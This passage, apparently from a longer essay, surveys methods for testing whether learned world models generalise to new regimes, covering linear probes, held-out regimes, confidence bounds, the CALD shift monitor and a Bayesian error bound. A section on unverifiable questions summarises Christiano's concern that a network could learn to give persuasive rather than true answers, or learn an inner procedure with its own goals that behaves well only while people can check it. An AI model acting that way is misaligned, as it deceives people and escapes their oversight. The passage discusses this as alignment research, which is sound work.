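Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so the test itself might cause a poor result. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment without changing the trained network. They fitted only a linear formula that converts the network's internal activations into a force. On 50 sets of unfamiliar systems, the formula's output correlated at 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. A linear formula applied directly to the planets' positions reached only 0.45, so the network had computed much of what the force depends on.

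Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, although the original training data covered many masses. Fine-tuning on this narrow set weakened the network's information about speed and distance. In another experiment, fine-tuning hid a failure. Networks trained on simulated supernovae predicted them badly, and a linear formula recovered almost nothing about the explosions' energy, with an average error of 140%. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently by teaching the network the task from scratch.

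These results show that the orbit network contained information about force, but not that it would use it to extrapolate. Similarly, GPT-3.5-turbo could state medical relationships that had little influence on its predictions. The probe's result is still relevant to a user who plans to fine-tune a model on a few examples, because that fine-tuning will do the same damage. The linear formula is a better guide for a network that will stay frozen.

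In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and learned only roughly which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues instead entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received as input. The table shows how well a linear formula could recover two kinds of quantity from the network's activations, where 1 is perfect.

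| Past positions visible | Force on the planet | Shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's laws explain the difference. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A network given only two past positions has to compute the acceleration, which depends on the force, while one given a hundred can fit an ellipse and continue it, as Kepler did. The networks given more past positions predicted orbits more accurately, so a designer who chose by accuracy would reject the more Newtonian network. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in radically new conditions.

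Their remedy depends on every planet in their data orbiting the same mass. If the mass varied, the network would need at least three positions, not two, to infer how strongly the star pulls.

### Holding out whole regimes

A more direct test is to change the conditions themselves. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) combines both approaches in its design, which gives networks 25 known forces per orbit and also varies the star's mass and the number of bodies. An ordinary test set can't do this, because a random split puts every condition into both the training data and the test data. The alternative is to hold out a whole regime, such as one country, one material or one strength of gravity:

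1. Divide the data into regimes.
2. Decide how large an error counts as a failure.
3. Set one regime aside, train the model on the others, and test it on the one set aside.
4. Repeat for every regime and count the failures.

Testing models in unfamiliar conditions can reveal differences that ordinary tests miss. In *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models from Imposed Structure* (2026), two models learned how a fluid moves at a gravity of 1.0 and then predicted its motion at 1.5. One had a structure that kept the effect of gravity separate, and its error stayed at about 7 × 10⁻¹¹. The other model's error rose from 0.00003 at the familiar gravity to 1.06 at the new one. *Learning Compositional Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) trained networks on systems with a single force, such as gravity or drag, and tested them on systems with several. All the networks did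 well with one force, but most did much worse with combinations.

The measure of failure also matters. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that learn an internal model of their surroundings and use it to control simulated objects, such as a pendulum. Some agents that worked from images did the task well even though their internal predictions went wrong within a few steps, because other parts of the agent had learned to compensate. When the researchers removed those parts and used only the internal model for planning, performance fell sharply on two of the three tasks. A tester who wants to know whether the internal model will stay accurate in unfamiliar conditions therefore has to measure its predictions as well as the agent's success.

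Some new regimes are much further from the training data than others, and a lemma in *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) expresses this as a number. Suppose gravity g affects the motion through a constant and a term proportional to g. The bound on the squared error at a new gravity is then the average squared error in training multiplied by

1 + (g − mean)² / variance,

where the mean and variance describe gravity in the training data. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the factor is 5 at g = 5 and about 136 at g = 9.8. If gravity never varied in training, as with the engineer's recycled metal, the lemma gives no bound at all. It also requires the tester to know how gravity enters the law, which the training data may not reveal.

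It is hard to keep a set of conditions out of a language model's training text, because that text covers so much. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) instead invents worlds with altered physical laws. In one of them, gravity weakens in proportion to distance rather than to the square of distance, and a constant force pushes everything north. A language model that studied this world found the law of gravity but missed the northward force, and scored 4 out of 10 for its explanation.

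### What fourteen successes can show

Suppose a tester holds out 14 regimes and the model passes in all of them. If the model fails in a share p of regimes, the chance of seeing no failures in 14 is (1 − p)^14. This chance is 5% when p is 19%, so the 95% upper confidence bound on p is 19%. Testing a million cases per regime would not lower the bound, because the number of regimes would still be 14. Lowering the bound to 5% would take 59 regimes without a failure, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

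The calculation assumes that the tested regimes and the next one are independent draws from the same population. If the 14 regimes are seven pairs of near-duplicates, the bound rises to 35%. If instead one in ten future regimes is of a kind that the tester never sampled, the model might fail in all of those, and the bound becomes 27%.

A tester can partly check whether the next regime belongs to the same population. If it does, it is exchangeable with the other 14, so the chance that it has the highest temperature of all 15 is 1/15, or 6.7%. The same is true of any other measured feature. A new regime that is hotter than all the others is some evidence against the assumption. But the test needs at least 19 earlier regimes to reach the usual 5% threshold, however extreme the new temperature is. A tester who compares many features should also expect some to be extreme by chance.

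The tester can also hold out the latest or most unusual regimes together, for example by training on the ten oldest factories and testing on the four newest. This resembles real use more closely, but four successes out of four give an upper bound of 53% on the failure rate.

Neither check covers a feature that nobody recorded. Justifying the assumption then depends on knowing why regimes differ. A physicist has good reason to expect stronger gravity to act the same way as weaker gravity, but an inspector who has seen 14 countries may have no comparable reason to expect the fifteenth to be similar.

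### A warning when conditions change

If conditions might change without notice, a monitor can compare each new batch of cases with familiar ones. This is especially useful for PFNs, because in the synthetic datasets they learn from, the examples and the cases to predict usually come from the same distribution. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a monitor called CALD, which does not need the correct answers for the new batch.

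CALD briefly retrains the last layers of the PFN to reverse its original predictions on the new batch while keeping it correct on an "anchor set" of familiar cases with known answers. If the new batch resembles the anchor set, changes that reverse the predictions on the batch also spoil those on the anchor set. The network can achieve both goals if the batch is very different, so an unusually low loss on the anchor set after retraining is a warning that the batch may be unfamiliar.

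CALD first repeats the procedure with 50 familiar batches to establish what is unusual. It then raises an alarm if the new batch gives a lower anchor loss than about 95% of those batches. A new batch from the familiar distribution is exchangeable with the other 50, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%.

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD on 14 datasets with a distribution shift, using two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL. In seven datasets the shift was harmful, lowering accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points. In the other seven it was benign, meaning accuracy fell by less or rose. The table shows the average results in each group for CALD and two of the 15 simpler monitors they tried. One uses only the network's confidence in its predictions, and the other, GradOrth, uses the gradients that training would produce.

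| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Silence on benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| Confidence only | 95% | 45% |
| GradOrth | 76% | 64% |

CALD with TabICL has the best combination here, but on average it is only slightly better than monitoring the network's confidence. The difference is larger on some datasets. When a shift in the Adult Income data raised accuracy by nine points, the confidence monitor always gave an alarm and CALD never did. On a bank's marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, CALD almost always gave an alarm with either network.

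These results also depend on the learning rate, which Nguyen and colleagues chose for each dataset using known shifted data. The 7% limit on false alarms does not cover choosing the rate this way. With a fixed learning rate, which the limit does cover, the method detected shifts about equally well on average.

Some false alarms are unavoidable because CALD responds to many kinds of change in the inputs, but a change lowers accuracy only if more cases fall where the network makes mistakes. CALD can also miss a change in the relationship between inputs and outputs. For example, if a worn machine starts making more defective parts at the same settings, the inputs look the same as before.

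The theorem behind CALD gives a lower bound on how far the expected anchor loss falls when the batch has shifted:

Tη(γ − εB) − a term of order T²η².

Here T is the number of training steps and η is the learning rate. The number γ measures how strongly the two goals conflict on familiar data, ε measures how much they still interact on shifted data, and B is a constant. The theorem guarantees a lower loss only if ε is less than γ/B and the training steps are small. But ε is guaranteed to approach zero only as the overlap between the familiar and shifted distributions disappears. If they overlap, some shifted cases resemble familiar ones, and the goals still conflict on those.

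Nguyen and colleagues estimated these numbers for ten datasets, and none met the condition. The theorem therefore covers only extreme shifts. For moderate shifts, the support comes from experiments, where the conflict between the goals was weaker on shifted data in nine of the ten datasets.

One could instead give the PFN a prior that includes change, as in Drift-Resilient TabPFN, which learns from synthetic data whose causal relationships change over time. On the same 14 datasets, this prior did not close the performance gap. Average accuracy on the shifted data was 1.4 points lower than with the standard prior, and 2.2 points lower on the harmful shifts, all of which remained harmful. A prior over shifts also needs a reference population, and gradual change over time is a poor model for a switch from one style of picture to another.

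### Questions whose answers nobody can check

The tests on held-out regimes require known answers. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa suggests that a model that does well where people know the truth would deserve more trust where they don't. This again assumes that questions with known answers are like those without. Paul Christiano argued in 2020 that the two kinds may differ in an important way, and that neural networks' wrong prior matters most for questions whose answers nobody can check.

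A network trained on questions that people can check could learn to give the true answer or whichever answer people would find most convincing. Both policies fit the training data if people judge those questions correctly, so which one the network learns depends on its prior. Christiano thinks the second policy may well be simpler, because it deals only with things people can verify, and neural networks tend to favour simple functions. Training on more questions of the same kind would not correct the choice, just as more parts without recycled metal would not correct w₂.

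Christiano also fears that a network with a poor prior might learn an internal procedure that has a better prior and goals of its own. Such a procedure could predict well while people can check the results, then behave differently once they can't. He is unsure how serious either problem is in practice.

He proposes letting human judgments guide the generalization. In the simplest version, people study the old data and make forecasts for a random sample of the new questions. A network learns to imitate those forecasts and then answers the rest. The step from old conditions to new ones then depends on human beliefs, while the network only has to generalize between questions from the same set.

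If there is too much old data for anyone to study, a program searches for background notes Z that explain it. The best notes maximize

log Prior(Z) + sum of log P(y | x, Z) over the old data.

People, or networks that imitate them, judge how plausible the notes Z are and how probable each known answer y would be if the notes were true. For planetary motion, the notes might contain the laws of physics. For the engineer, they might describe how impurities in recycled metal affect a part's size. This would replace an arbitrary prior for w₂ with an informed one, but the informed prior could still be miscalibrated, as the students' prior for the reigns of pharaohs was.

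When Christiano published the idea, a reader objected that it only moves the problem to the network that imitates the people, which still has a strange prior. Christiano replied that people can label as many randomly chosen new questions as necessary, and that neural networks do well when the training and test questions come from the same distribution.

Another reader pointed out that this still allows rare disasters. Suppose a network learns from N human answers, then answers 10N more questions, and gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. It has a 90% chance of answering the N training questions without a catastrophe, but a 63% chance of causing at least one in the 10N questions that follow. Christiano agreed that random sampling guarantees only average quality and that rare failures need a separate solution. He also accepted that the new questions will keep changing.

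Later criticism has focused on the notes. To compete with an ordinary network, Z has to contain everything useful that such a network would learn from the data, which could be far too much for anyone to read. Christiano first hoped that another network could represent a huge Z and show people the relevant parts. He later became less optimistic and came to expect that Z would have to look much like the weights of the ordinary network. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, reached a similar view in 2022.

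People would then have to judge how plausible an object is when they can see only small pieces of it. A few relevant pieces may be enough to answer one question, but plausibility depends on how all the pieces fit together, because two statements can each seem plausible and still contradict each other.

### A bound that allows for changing conditions

There is a mathematical limit on how much prediction error a wrong prior can cause, even when conditions change. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound on the prediction error of a neural network that learns by Bayes' theorem. The bound holds for any sequence of inputs, whereas most such results assume that all inputs come from one distribution.

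Let w\* be any setting of the network's weights, for example one that predicts well in both the old and the new conditions. For N yes-or-no questions, the learner's expected total log loss in bits is at most

C + Nε + the expected total log loss of w\*.

Anyone applying the bound can choose the tolerance ε. C is the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of the prior whose predictions match those of w\* to within ε on every possible input. C is therefore similar to Boopathy and colleagues' measure of how much bias a task needs.

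The proof starts from the marginal likelihood, which determines the learner's total log loss. The marginal likelihood is an average over all weight settings, so it is at least as large as the contribution from the settings close to w\*. This step does not depend on where the inputs came from.

The bound assumes that the learner updates exactly by Bayes' theorem, which ordinary training does not do. It also assumes that the learner's prior is a known distribution over the weights. Bushnaq uses a uniform prior but notes that a Gaussian would also work. The bound is useful only if the prior gives a reasonable share of its probability to weights that predict well in the new conditions. How large C is for real networks is an open question. Ruling out some inputs in advance, such as very bright images, can make C smaller, but the bound then doesn't cover those inputs if they appear.

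Even a small C permits a run of bad predictions. Suppose C is 100 bits and ε is negligible. A forecast that gives 99% probability to the wrong answer adds 6.6 bits of loss, so the learner could make about 15 more such mistakes than w\*. They would hardly matter if they were spread over a million questions. But if the learner's favoured explanation agrees with w\* in all the old conditions, all 15 could come immediately after the conditions change.

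The limit of 15 also assumes that the learner receives the correct answer after each prediction and updates on it. When nobody can check the answers, the learner gets no corrections and can repeat the same mistake indefinitely.
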